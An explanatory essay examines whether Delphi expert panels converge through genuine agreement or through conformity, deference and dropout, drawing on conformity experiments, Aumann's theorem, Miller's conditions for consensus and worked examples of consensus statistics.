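# Does a Delphi Panel's Convergence Show Agreement or Conformity?

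## What a Delphi panel does and why its answers draw together

The Delphi method collects expert judgement on questions that nobody can yet settle by measurement. A group of experts, called a Delphi panel, answers the same questions in repeated anonymous rounds, and between rounds the experts learn something about each other's answers. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that did much of its early work for the US Air Force, devised the method in the early 1950s. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) introduced it to the scientific journals in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, describing its purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

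Most panels end with a narrower range of answers than they began with. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, described a series of RAND trials in which a wide first-round spread usually shrank with every later round, mostly between the first and the second. This narrowing from round to round is called convergence. It does not always happen, and in a few early exercises opinion settled around two separate values instead. When it does happen, the experts may have come to agree, they may have yielded to the majority, or the people who disagreed may have stopped answering.

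Much published advice depends on which of these took place. Dmitry Khodyakov, a social scientist at RAND, and his colleagues found about 20,000 articles that used or discussed the method. Khodyakov (2023) reports in *Generating evidence using the Delphi method* that almost half of them appeared in the 2010s and another third in the first two and a half years of the 2020s, and that nearly two-thirds were in medical journals. Panels help to write clinical guidelines, set research priorities and make forecasts. The experts' consensus often substitutes for empirical evidence that does not exist, Khodyakov notes, so a reader has little to check it against.

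### The course of a panel

Khodyakov lists four characteristics of a Delphi panel: anonymity, repeated data collection, feedback to the participants, and a statistical rule for combining many answers into one group answer. In an invented example that uses all four, nine engineers estimate over three rounds how many years a new type of bridge will stand before it needs replacing.

In the first round, each engineer works alone and sends the organisers a number, usually with a written reason, called a rationale. The numbers are 20, 30, 35, 40, 50, 55, 60, 80 and 120. The organisers work out the median, 50, and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers, from 35 to 60. They then choose what to send back as controlled feedback. This may be the median alone, a histogram of all nine answers, the rationales, or some mixture, and it does not name who gave which answer.

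In the second round, each engineer sees that material beside their own earlier number and may change or keep it. The third round repeats this step with a new summary. The organisers stop after a preset number of rounds, or when the answers meet a consensus threshold, the numerical rule for declaring a consensus.

Some versions ask more of panellists whose answers are far from the middle. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) described a procedure with four questionnaires in which the organisers invite everyone outside the interquartile range to defend their answer or reconsider it. (Helmer-Hirschberg is the Olaf Helmer of the 1963 paper.) On the bridge panel, that means extra work for the engineers who said 20, 30, 80 and 120, while the one who said 50 doesn't have to explain it, even if it was a guess. The rule is meant to bring out what an outlying expert may know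 and the others have missed, but it also makes moving toward the middle the easiest way to avoid the extra work.

Later variants loosened the anonymity. In the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, which dates from the 1990s, panellists rate the questions, usually meet in person to discuss their disagreements with a moderator, and then rate again. Khodyakov says this breaks one of Delphi's defining features, but that people accept it because panellists often want to know something about one another and to argue directly. ExpertLens, an online system he and his colleagues built in the late 2000s, keeps names hidden and lets panellists argue on a moderated discussion board. Readers of a "modified Delphi" study therefore need to check whether the panellists were anonymous to one another.

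### The bombing-requirements experiment

The best-known early panel dealt with nuclear war. Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many 20-kiloton, Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The figures that follow come from a modern retelling, heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The panel was made up of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first anonymous estimates ran from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After further questionnaires the range was 167 to 360, though elsewhere the article gives the upper end as 367.

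The original report stayed top secret for ten years. RAND later released an abridged and revised version, *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts*. The work was part of a series of experiments that RAND called "Project Delphi" internally.

The highest estimate was a hundred times the lowest at the start and a little over twice the lowest at the end. The top of the range also moved proportionally more than the bottom. If all seven experts stayed to the end, the one who began at 5,000 came down by a factor of at least thirteen, while the one who began at 50 had to rise only about threefold.

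This arithmetic doesn't explain why the experts changed their estimates. Some of the hundredfold gap may have come from different readings of the question. In heise online's wording, it asks what it takes to "destroy" a country, and an expert who thinks of flattened cities will count different targets from one who thinks of halted arms production. Or the economists may have learned from the vulnerability specialist how much damage one bomb does to a factory, which would be a real gain in knowledge. Or the expert at 5,000 may have felt foolish. We can't choose among these explanations without knowing what each panellist saw between rounds, and the phrase in Dalkey and Helmer's abstract, "controlled opinion feedback", could describe either a bare median or a full exchange of arguments.

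### Six causes of a narrower range

Suppose the bridge panel's answers are much closer together in the third round than in the first. At least six things could have caused the change, in this panel or any other.

- The wording became clearer. Some engineers took "replacing" to mean demolition and others took it to mean a new road deck. The organisers define the word, and the answers close up although nobody has learned anything about bridges.
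- Panellists corrected mistakes. The engineer who wrote 120 had used the traffic figures for a footbridge.
- A rationale persuaded them. One engineer points out that road salt will corrode the cables, and others who had not thought of salt lower their estimates.
- They deferred to knowledge they supposed the others to have. The engineer at 80 sees that seven of the other eight said 60 or less, concludes that they must have data she lacks, and moves to 65 without having read a single reason.
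- They gave way to conformity pressure, the wish not to stand apart from the group. The engineer at 120 still believes in 120 and writes 70.
- The dissenters left. This is selective attrition: dropout that is more common among people holding one view than among people holding another. If the four engineers outside the interquartile range tire of defending themselves and quit, the remaining answers are 35, 40, 50, 55 and 60. The median is still 50, the full range has shrunk from 100 years to 25, and nobody has changed their mind.

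Several of these causes can operate on one panel, and even on one person, but some are much more useful than others to someone who has to rely on the result. Clearer wording and corrected mistakes remove noise, so the disagreement that remains is about the bridge. A good rationale adds knowledge that most of the panel did not have.

Deference is harder to classify as agreement or conformity. Moving toward the answers of people who know more is sensible. But if all nine engineers move toward the median because each assumes that the other eight are better informed, the third-round answers look more certain than the first-round answers but reflect no more knowledge.

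### What anonymity removes and what it leaves

Psychologists separated deference from conformity pressure at about the time RAND was developing the method. Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 paper *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* defined informational influence as influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". It defined normative influence, which the list above calls conformity pressure, as influence "to conform with the positive expectations" of another. Meeting such expectations brings approval or solidarity, while failing to meet them brings alienation. The "other" can be a person, a group or oneself, since people feel bound by their own earlier judgements.

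The two usually occur together, and Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate them with a task borrowed from the psychologist Solomon Asch. A student had to say which of three lines matched a given line. The correct answer was easy to see, but on 24 of the 36 trials three other supposed participants had all given the same wrong answer. In the face-to-face condition, these three were accomplices in the room. In the anonymous condition, the student sat behind a partition, pressed a button to answer, and saw the others' "answers" as lights that the experimenters controlled. Some students also wrote down their own judgement before they learned what the others had said. Deutsch and Gerard counted how often each student repeated the group's error.

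| Condition | Average errors per student |
|---|---|
| Face to face, nothing written down | 7.08 |
| Anonymous, nothing written down | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, as a team competing for theatre tickets | 12.47 |
| Anonymous, own answer first written on a pad and then erased | 3.90 |
| Face to face, own answer first written on a signed sheet | 2.52 |
| Anonymous, own answer first written on a signed sheet | 1.38 |

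Anonymity alone removed about a sixth of the errors. Asch's students who judged the lines alone had averaged well under one error each, so most of the group's effect persisted despite the partition. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the remainder mainly to informational influence, meaning that students treated the other three people's answers as evidence about the lines. This interpretation needs some caution because their questionnaires showed that many students had not understood that nobody could identify them. For those students, the partition did little more than hide the accomplices' reactions. Some of the remaining 5.92 errors per student may therefore reflect conformity pressure that proper anonymity would have removed.

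The condition with theatre tickets as a prize is more relevant to a Delphi panel. These students sat behind the same partitions and pressed the same buttons as those in the ordinary anonymous condition, but the experimenters told them that they formed a team and that the teams with the fewest errors would win the tickets. They made twice as many errors, although the prize rewarded accuracy. Seven of the fifteen mentioned, without prompting, a sense of obligation to the others, while nobody in the ordinary anonymous condition did. Part of the increase might be informational, if the shared prize made teammates seem more trustworthy. Deutsch and Gerard replied that the students had no prior experience of each other, and that in both conditions the others were plainly trying to answer correctly.

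RAND's own laboratory looked much like this one. INFORMS's *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment* reproduces a photograph from the RAND archives that shows the participants in separate cubicles. This arrangement removes the pressures that depend on seeing or identifying other panellists. A senior professor cannot intimidate a junior one, a fluent speaker gains no advantage from speaking well, and a panellist can abandon a position without colleagues watching. Khodyakov credits anonymity with reducing groupthink and the influence of dominant personalities, and the drop from 7.08 errors to 5.92 is at least consistent with that.

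Other pressures require only that panellists know where the group stands. A panellist can see that they are the outlier, and may dislike it even if nobody else can tell who they are. They may feel that they owe the panel a result, especially if the invitation said that the aim was consensus. And panellists are usually anonymous only to each other, because the organisers must know who gave which answer to send each person their earlier number and to ask the outliers for reasons.

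The rows on written answers show the opposite. Students who had put their own judgement on a signed sheet hardly followed the group, and even a note that was then erased cut errors by a third. A Delphi panellist is in a similar position from the second round on, because their earlier answer is on file and in front of them. This protects honest dissent, but it can protect a mistake just as well. A holdout, a panellist who keeps an answer far from the group's after seeing the feedback, may be well informed or may only feel committed.

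It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to experts. Each condition in the table had only eleven to fifteen students, who judged lines in a single session. Deutsch and Gerard found that the students followed the group somewhat more when they judged the lines from memory, making 2.60 errors against 2.20 when the lines were in view. A panel forecasting the effects of an unbuilt technology has nothing to look at, which suggests that both kinds of influence would be stronger. But Deutsch and Gerard also hypothesized, without testing it, that people who think others know as little as they do themselves have little reason to treat the others' answers as evidence.

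### A political use for a consensus

The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it. One is "strong public buy-in", and the other is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and be able to control it. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the announcement by the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit organisation behind the statement, quotes these conditions. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reproduces the paragraph that precedes the statement, which describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

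An opinion poll is the obvious way to measure public buy-in, and thezvi reports that in the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% favoured the status quo. There is no equally familiar way to measure scientific consensus, and the sentence does not include a procedure for establishing it, a list of disciplines or a consensus threshold. A Delphi panel would be a natural candidate because it produces a number and has a long record in medicine.

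A government or a company that wanted the prohibition lifted could convene such a panel and publish its final round. To meet the statement's wording, the panel would have to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely and controllably, not only that this is possible. The panellists would also face a pressure that the students who judged lines did not. Each would know that their answer might help to lift or keep the prohibition, and the organisers would know who gave it.

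## Deciding what would count as genuine agreement

A panel convened to meet the terms of the Statement on Superintelligence could finish with every expert close to the same number. Its commissioners might well want to call that a consensus, so readers need a definition of agreement before they see the data. Panellists genuinely agree if their shared view rests on reasons they hold, and they would keep that view without knowing how many others shared it. This definition excludes some cases in which experts behave rationally and includes cases in which they are all wrong.

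### Averaging without reasons

Suppose five experts put the probability of some event at 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The organisers send back only the median, 20%, and each expert moves halfway toward it. The second-round answers are 12.5, 15, 20, 30 and 50%. The range has halved, from 75 points to 37.5, and the median is still 20%. Two more rounds like this would bring all five within 10 points of one another, without the experts exchanging any reasons or learning anything more about the event.

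The statistician Morris DeGroot gave the general form of this process in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974). Each expert assigns a weight to every member of the group, themselves included, and replaces their answer with the weighted average:

pᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁p₁(t) + wᵢ₂p₂(t) + … + wᵢₙpₙ(t)

Here pᵢ(t) is expert i's answer in round t, and wᵢ₁ is the weight expert i gives expert 1. No weight is negative, each expert's weights add up to 1, and in the basic model they stay the same in every round. In the example, the expert at 20% puts all the weight on their own answer, while the other four split theirs equally between themselves and the expert at 20%. The group will reach a single value if, by some round, at least one expert's first answer has influenced everyone's, directly or through other experts.

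The weights determine that value. Suppose Ann starts at 10% and gives 0.9 of her weight to her own answer and 0.1 to Ben's, while Ben starts at 70% and weights the two answers equally. After one round they are at 16% and 40%, after two they are at 18.4% and 28%, and eventually both converge on 20%. Ann's first answer has five times as much influence on the result as Ben's, whether she has better evidence or is merely stubborn.

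### Lehrer and Wagner's weights of respect

The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner argued in *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981) that repeated weighted averaging can be a rational way to agree. The weights in their model measure respect, or how far each member trusts each other member's judgement on the question. Lehrer later wrote in *Consensus in art and science* that the members' probabilities converge on a consensual probability if enough links of respect connect the members.

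Lehrer and Wagner's main argument is that consistency requires Ben to move towards Ann's view if he thinks she deserves some weight and knows she disagrees with him. If he doesn't move, he is treating her as though she deserved none. On their view, he has to keep moving for as long as he and Ann disagree.

The first averaging step is easier to defend than the later ones. Ann's second-round answer of 16% already includes a tenth of Ben's original 70%. When Ben averages again, part of what he takes from Ann is his own first answer, and he has learned nothing new about the question since the last round, only that Ann changed her answer. Lehrer and Wagner allowed the weights in later steps to measure instead how good each member is at recognising expertise. That makes sense for one step, since an engineer who knows little about corrosion may know who does. A few steps later, the weights have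 to measure how well members judge the judges of judges, and nobody could assign those weights with any confidence.

Respect for other panelists' judgment doesn't determine which kind of average to use either. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 40% is 25% and the geometric mean is 20%. Lehrer and Wagner's argument for revising one's estimate gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

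A more basic problem with applying this model to a Delphi panel is that panellists can't assign respect to colleagues they can't identify. Someone who sees only the median and moves toward it is giving weight to a position in the distribution, regardless of who holds it. Rationales would at least let panellists judge the quality of one another's thinking. Without them, a panel may converge exactly as the DeGroot formula describes and still lack the respect-based weights that Lehrer and Wagner thought made convergence rational.

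### What Aumann's theorem does and does not license

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) offers a better argument for moving toward a number given without reasons. It proves that two people with the same prior must give an event the same probability once their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. A prior is the probability a person holds before receiving any private evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

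The proof starts with the set of all situations compatible with what the two people have in common knowledge. This set divides according to the evidence the first person might have, and she would give the event the same probability whichever evidence she had, since otherwise her probability would not be common knowledge. Her probability is therefore also the event's probability across the whole set. The same reasoning applies to the second person. Since the event has only one probability across the whole set, their probabilities are equal.

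Aumann illustrated the result with a coin of unknown bias, where every degree of bias is equally likely at the start. Two people each toss it once in private, and one sees heads and the other tails. The first now gives heads on the next toss a probability of 2/3, and the second gives it 1/3. When they tell each other these probabilities, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. They have shared all their evidence without giving any reasons. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted on the economics site Econlib, call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

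Aumann mentioned Delphi as a "practical" method of reaching agreement on probabilities. He wrote that reconciling such numbers makes sense if people are implicitly exchanging information, but not if their priors differ. Priors are quite likely to differ on a question such as the safety of an unbuilt technology. *The Complexity of Agreement* points out that people might weigh the same evidence by different criteria, and that a common prior removes this difficulty by assumption. Experts who respect one another can therefore be reasonable and still disagree.

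Even with a common prior, a number may not show how much evidence it is based on. In Aumann's second example, each person makes several tosses without knowing how many the other has made. One sees three heads and a tail, the other three tails and a head. Their probabilities are again 2/3 and 1/3, the same as after one toss each. Aumann thought that they should revise these somewhat after exchanging them, and that further exchanges would make them equal, but that a single exchange would not clearly do so. Delphi feedback can convey even less, because a median sent to everyone may be common knowledge while the separate answers that produced it are not.

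Rational exchange also looks different from averaging. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, works through a case with nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, in which Bob and Carly estimate the probability that the true state is 3 or 4. Bob knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so he says 1/3. Carly knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so she says 1/2. After hearing each other, they both repeat their numbers. If Bob's evidence had pointed to 4, 5 or 6, he would have learned from Carly's answer that the state was 4 and raised his estimate to 1. Because he didn't change his estimate, Carly can rule out 4, and she lowers hers to 1/3. They end at Bob's starting number rather than at the midpoint. On a panel, a holdout's refusal to move may be informative in the same way.

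Aumann's theorem doesn't guarantee that the shared answer is a good one. On the bridge panel, for example, one engineer might know which of two steels the supplier delivered, and another might know which of two salts the road crews will use. The first steel rusts with the first salt and the second steel with the second salt, while the other two pairings are harmless. All four pairings are equally likely beforehand. Each engineer, knowing only the steel or only the salt, puts the chance of rust at 50%. They agree from the first round and have no reason to change their estimates, although exchanging reasons once would move them both to 0% or both to 100%.

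*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives an abstract version of this case and a condition that rules it out. If each piece of evidence is less useful to someone who already has the others, people who agree will be close to the answer they would give with all their evidence pooled. The bridge engineers fail this condition because knowing about the salt helps only someone who also knows about the steel. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) contains a related theorem that if pieces of evidence are independent once the true answer is fixed, people who agree on a probability have already exchanged everything relevant. Organisers who collect only numbers can't tell whether their panel's evidence meets either condition.

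### Deference and double counting

Aumann's coin also shows why sensible deference can mislead someone who reads only the final round. After h heads and t tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2). Three experts toss the coin once each. Two see heads and say 67%, and the third sees tails and says 33%. They then learn one another's answers. Because they know that everyone tossed once, they can all work out that there were two heads and one tail, so all three answer 3/5, or 60%.

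The third expert was right to nearly double her answer without hearing a reason, which is how informational influence should work. Suppose an official sees only the last round. Three experts think heads more likely than tails, so the official treats their answers as three independent observations of heads and arrives at 4/5, or 80%. But the third expert's new answer was high because of the other two tosses, so the official has counted those tosses twice and left out the tail.

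Panellists can make the same mistake among themselves. If two experts each see one head, both start at 2/3 and correctly move to 3/4 when they compare answers. If each then treats the other's 3/4 as evidence of two more heads, they move to 5/6, and the same error takes them to 9/10 in the next round. They become more confident each time without any new coin tosses.

So a panel of thirty that has converged by deference may offer a sound best estimate, but it doesn't offer thirty separate pieces of support for that estimate. The first-round answers, given before anyone could defer, are a better guide to how much separate evidence there was. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose argument Boaz Miller discusses in the paper below, argues that in the extreme case, where a group blindly follows a guru, its consensus deserves no more credence than the guru's own view. Goldman also holds that someone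 who critically reflects on another person's view before accepting it has a partly independent belief. A panellist adds a judgement of her own if she lowers her estimate after reading the argument about road salt and checking it against what she knows of cables, but not if she lowers it because seven others are lower.

### Miller's conditions for a consensus based on knowledge

Lehrer, Wagner and Aumann all described ideally rational people. Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, avoids that assumption and asks when an outsider who can't check a claim has reason to believe it because experts agree. He answers that the outsider has reason when shared knowledge is the best explanation of the consensus. The outsider has to rule out that the experts are right by luck, that they are wrong because of a common bias or misleading evidence, and that they agreed for some purpose other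 than truth. An example of the last is a 1956 report on atomic radiation from the US National Academy of Sciences. Leading geneticists hid serious disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject.

Miller proposes three conditions, which a consensus can meet to varying degrees. The first, which he calls social calibration, is that the experts use their key terms in the same sense and accept the same standards of evidence. The document from the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo may have fallen short of this, because it left "family planning" and "women's empowerment" open to different readings. A Delphi panel has the same problem if half its members take "safe" to mean no deaths and the other half take it to mean no extinction.

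The second condition is apparent consilience of evidence. Several kinds of evidence, produced by different methods, should seem to support the conclusion, and the group should not ignore or suppress evidence against it. Miller asks only that the evidence *seem* to fit together because there is no agreed method for weighing, say, animal studies against studies of patients.

His remaining condition, social diversity, guards against a problem that can't be detected in evidence that looks sound. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, backed by several types of study with no obvious flaw in common. An outsider then learns that tobacco companies paid for all of them. The funding now explains the consensus better than shared knowledge does, and the outsider would want to see publicly funded researchers and non-smokers reach the same conclusion. The philosopher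 Jacob Stegenga disagrees that diversity is necessary in principle. Miller reports in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* that Stegenga thinks more rigorous methods of assessing evidence could serve the same purpose, and that too much diversity can interfere with them. An outsider who can't audit those methods still has good reason to ask who the panellists work for.

Miller treats consensus as something a group *accepts* as its position, which members can do without believing it. That suits a research community that needs a working assumption, but this part of his account fits a Delphi panel badly, because experts on a Delphi panel are supposed to give their own estimates. An expert who believes the figure is 120 years but accepts 70 for the sake of the group has answered the questionnaire incorrectly.

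### The same conclusion for different reasons

Requiring panellists to have the same reasons seems backwards. Two microscopes of different design that show the same structure are better evidence than one microscope used twice, because a flaw in one is unlikely to recur in the other. Similarly, two engineers who both arrive at 50 years, one from corrosion data and the other from traffic loads, support the figure more strongly than two who read the same corrosion study.

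This objection is right about the evidence, and the definition of genuine agreement should change accordingly. Panellists must have reasons, which may differ, and must share an understanding of the question and of what would count as evidence. Steve Fuller, whose work Miller discusses, also requires a common conceptual understanding, because a group whose members each have private grounds resembles the respondents to an opinion poll, who may not have understood the question the same way. Miller replies that physicists who interpret quantum mechanics in incompatible ways still use the same mathematics to describe the same experiments, and that this is enough for a real consensus on what the theory predicts.

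Different reasons can also conflict, though. Suppose one engineer says the bridge will last 50 years because she expects little salt and thin cables, and another says 50 because he expects heavy salt and thick cables. Their numbers match, but they disagree about both facts. If she is right about the salt and he is right about the cables, the bridge will last much longer than 50 years. Independent reasons add support for an estimate only when they can all be true together, and nobody can check this unless the panellists write their reasons down.

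Different people can also reach the same wrong answer by different routes. Aviezer Tucker's *The epistemic significance of consensus* (2003) argues that if a large and varied group agrees without coercion, shared knowledge is the most likely explanation, because so many different biases are unlikely to all favour the same answer. Miller's counterexample is the belief, held for about thirty years from the mid-1950s, that excess acid causes stomach ulcers. Three largely separate influences favoured this mistaken belief: a prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the rival theory that bacteria were responsible, accepted physiology made the stomach seem too acidic for bacteria to survive in, and drug companies had little interest in a cure that would replace long-term sales of antacids.

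Miller adds that if each of 100 people has a 95% chance of believing some claim, the chance that all of them do is below 1%, but the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%. Tucker's argument is persuasive when consensus means unanimity, but any lower threshold weakens it.

### A working test

The practical question is whether each panellist would give the same answer if they knew all the reasons the panel has produced but not how many people held each view.

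"All the reasons" has to include other people's reasons. If the two engineers who knew about the steel and the salt had to keep only their own reasons, they would pass, since neither had changed their estimate. Once each has the other's information, both must move away from 50%, so they agreed at first only because each was missing part of the evidence.

Other cases from the bridge panel are easier to sort. The engineers who lowered their estimates because of the salt argument would keep the lower figures, as would the one who corrected a mistake in the traffic data. The engineer who wrote 70 while believing 120 would go back to 120. The one who moved from 80 to 65 because of the others' numbers would probably go back toward 80, so she fails the test even if her deference was sensible. Her 65 may be the better estimate, but it isn't further support for the group's view.

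Deferring to a stated finding can count as genuine agreement. If a rationale reads "I inspected the cables on three similar bridges and all had corroded within forty years", a panellist who can't repeat the inspection may still reasonably rely on it, and would do so even if only one person on the panel had made the claim.

An expert can pass the test and still be wrong. A doctor in 1960, for example, could have studied the published case against ulcer bacteria and found it convincing. The test is also hard to apply. Panellists asked to imagine not knowing how many others held each view may not know how much that knowledge affected them. A private re-ballot, a later secret vote with no group result on display, can't make them forget a median they have already seen.

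## Measuring how far the answers converged

Readers need to know how far panellists moved before they can ask why, but published Delphi studies often make the size of the movement hard to find out. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies from 2000 to 2009. Researchers claimed to assess consensus in 98 of them, but defined it in only 72 and chose the definition in advance in 64. The most common definition was percentage agreement, with a median threshold of 75%. *Consensus measurement in Delphi studies* (von der Gracht, 2012) counted 15 types of measure for consensus or stability and found that some researchers had made mistakes in their statistical tests.

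Percentage agreement has since become the usual measure of consensus in medicine. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, examined 287 studies that all stated a criterion for consensus, and 81% used percentage agreement.

"Consensus" also has two meanings, which *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* distinguishes as agreement with a statement and agreement among the panellists. If twenty engineers all strongly disagree that a bridge is safe, they agree perfectly with one another, but none of them supports the statement.

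### What each measure counts

Percentage agreement is

PA = 100 × k / n

where n panellists answered and k of them gave a rating in a range that the organisers chose, often 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. It ignores where everyone else is: the remaining 30% may be mildly unsure or firmly opposed. Because n includes only those who answered, the percentage can also rise simply because dissenters left.

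The measured level of consensus depends heavily on how much of the scale counts as agreement. Schifano and Niederberger describe a comparison in which Lange and colleagues applied a 75% cut-off to three-point, five-point and nine-point scales. Lange and colleagues found the most consensus on the nine-point scale and the least on the five-point scale, but they had counted a different number of points as agreement on each.

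The interquartile range is

IQR = Q₃ − Q₁

where a quarter of the answers lie below Q₁ and a quarter lie above Q₃. A common rule declares consensus when it is no more than 1 on a five-point scale. One wild answer barely affects it, which is useful if the answer was a typing error. But a minority smaller than a quarter of the panel can hold any view, however extreme, without widening it.

The standard deviation uses every answer:

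s = √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)]

Here xᵢ is panellist i's answer and x̄ is the mean. Squaring the distances gives a few outliers a lot of weight. *An accessible analytical approach for investigating what happens between the rounds* measures agreement by the standard deviation, provided the steps of the scale are equal. Few people could say whether the step from "no opinion" to "agree" is as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Probabilities have a similar problem, since 0.1% and 5% are less than half as far apart as 40% and 50%, although 5% is fifty times 0.1%.

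Some organisers count the panellists close to the median, m:

share within one point = 100 × (number with |xᵢ − m| ≤ 1) / n

On a five-point scale with a median of 3, the range within one point of the median runs from 2 to 4 and covers three of the five possible answers. Panellists who answered at random would put about 60% of their ratings in that range. On a nine-point scale, the same rule covers a third of the possible answers, so percentages from the two scales are not comparable.

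Agreement coefficients try to subtract the matches that chance would produce. The best known for panels is Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of panellists who gave the same rating, averaged over all the questions. Pₑ is the share expected if each panellist drew ratings at random from the panel's overall mix of ratings. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

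Kappa can be negative even when nearly everyone agrees. Suppose twenty panellists answer yes or no to ten questions, and on each question nineteen say yes and one says no. 90% of the pairs of answers match, but the overall mix of 95% yes and 5% no gives an expected share of 90.5% by chance, so kappa is −0.05. Kappa is useless for a single question because it always equals −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of panellists, whatever they answered. Unweighted kappa also treats ratings of 4 and 5 as being as far apart as ratings of 1 and 5.

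### Twenty ratings that pass and fail

Suppose twenty engineers rate the statement "This bridge needs an inspection every year" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four answer 5, eleven answer 4, one answers 3 and four answer 1.

| Rule | Result | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% answer 4 or 5 | 75% | Yes |
| At least 80% answer 4 or 5 | 75% | No |
| Interquartile range of 1 or less | 0.5 | Yes |
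| At least 70% give the same rating | 55% | No |

Researchers use both the 70% cut-off, which the 75% would meet, and the 80% cut-off, which it would not. *Information and counselling on post-mortem reproduction*, a study of fertility specialists, required 70% of the panel to answer "agree" or "strongly agree" on a five-point scale. *Towards a standardised definition of full-time culture*, a Norwegian protocol for a panel of about twenty, requires 80% and a median of at least 4. Neither cut-off is unusual. Among the studies Schifano and Niederberger examined, 87 used 70%, 49 used 75% and 67 used 80%. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* reports that cut-offs ranged from 20% to 100% in one of the earlier reviews it compares.

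The interquartile range would still be 0.5 if the four engineers who answered 1 had answered 3. Their answers do raise the standard deviation, to 1.39, but a different pattern of answers could give the same figure. Only the counts for each rating show that a fifth of the panel strongly disagreed.

### Two camps with the same middle

In another invented panel, twenty engineers rate from 1 to 9 how confident they are that the bridge can carry heavy lorries. In the first round, five answer 1, five answer 3, five answer 7 and five answer 9. In the second, ten answer 2 and ten answer 8.

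In both rounds, the mean and the median are 5, although nobody answered 5. Both would also be 5 if twenty engineers had all chosen 5. A report that gave only the mean or only the median would make the panel look moderately confident, even though half its members think the bridge is dangerous.

The interquartile range shows this split, since it is 6 in both rounds on a scale eight points long. Measures of change are less helpful. The standard deviation falls from 3.24 to 3.08, which counts as convergence. The share of pairs giving exactly the same rating more than doubles, from 21% to 47%, because ratings within each camp have moved closer together.

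Even the interquartile range can fail to show a split when one camp is larger than the other. If sixteen engineers answer 8 and four answer 2, the median is 8 and the interquartile range is zero.

### Agreement and stability

Answers are stable when they change little between rounds, whether or not the panellists agree. If the two camps on lorries repeat their 2s and 8s for three more rounds, their answers are completely stable but they still disagree. More questionnaires are unlikely to produce agreement, and the organisers should report the split.

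Agreement can also be unstable. *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* gives the results of a three-round panel of twelve people. In the first round, 27% strongly agreed with one statement, 55% agreed, 9% had no opinion and 9% disagreed. In the second, 100% chose "agree". In the third, 25% strongly agreed, 67% agreed and 8% had no opinion. The standard deviation of panellists' importance ratings for the statement fell from 2.50 to 1.45, then rose to 1.78, while the median stayed at 4.

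If the organisers had stopped after the second round, they would have announced unanimity. Some of that unanimity may have come from two of the twelve panellists not answering. The mean importance rating in that round was 4.10, which is possible with whole-number ratings only if ten of the twelve gave one.

Dajani, Sincoff and Talley argued in 1979 that organisers should check for stability before they ask about agreement. A measure associated with their work is the change in the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean:

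change = |s₂/x̄₂ − s₁/x̄₁|

where the subscripts stand for two consecutive rounds. If the change is close to zero, the organisers stop. This compares the group with itself, and a group's figures can stand still while its members change places. Chaffin and Talley therefore proposed in 1980 that organisers compare each panellist's answer in one round with the same person's answer in the next. If no individual changes, the group can't change either, but the reverse doesn't hold.

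An example in Kalaian and Kasim's *Terminating Sequential Delphi Survey Data Collection* (2012) illustrates the difference, though they offer it for another purpose. They invented ratings from eleven experts over two rounds and used a paired t-test to check whether the average change differed from zero. The mean rose from 2.73 to 3.55, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). They concluded that there was little change and that the organisers should drop the question.

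But ten of the eleven experts changed their rating. Six moved up and four moved down, and much of the movement cancelled out. The experts also moved further apart, with the standard deviation rising from 1.10 to 1.57. The coefficient of variation rose only from 0.40 to 0.44, so a stopping rule based on it might also have ended the panel. The correlation between the experts' first and second ratings was 0.04, so an expert's first rating was almost no help in predicting the second.

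Kalaian and Kasim say that the t-test needs at least thirty experts, and they advise using several methods together. But a larger panel wouldn't solve this problem, because equal moves up and down leave the mean unchanged in a panel of any size.

Comparing only consecutive rounds can also miss small changes that add up. The twelve-person panel's organisers calculated kappa between rounds to see how closely people's later answers matched their earlier ones. For one of the eight statements, *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* reports a kappa of 0.642 between the first and second rounds and 0.836 between the second and third. The increase suggests that answers were settling, but kappa between the first and third rounds was only 0.432.

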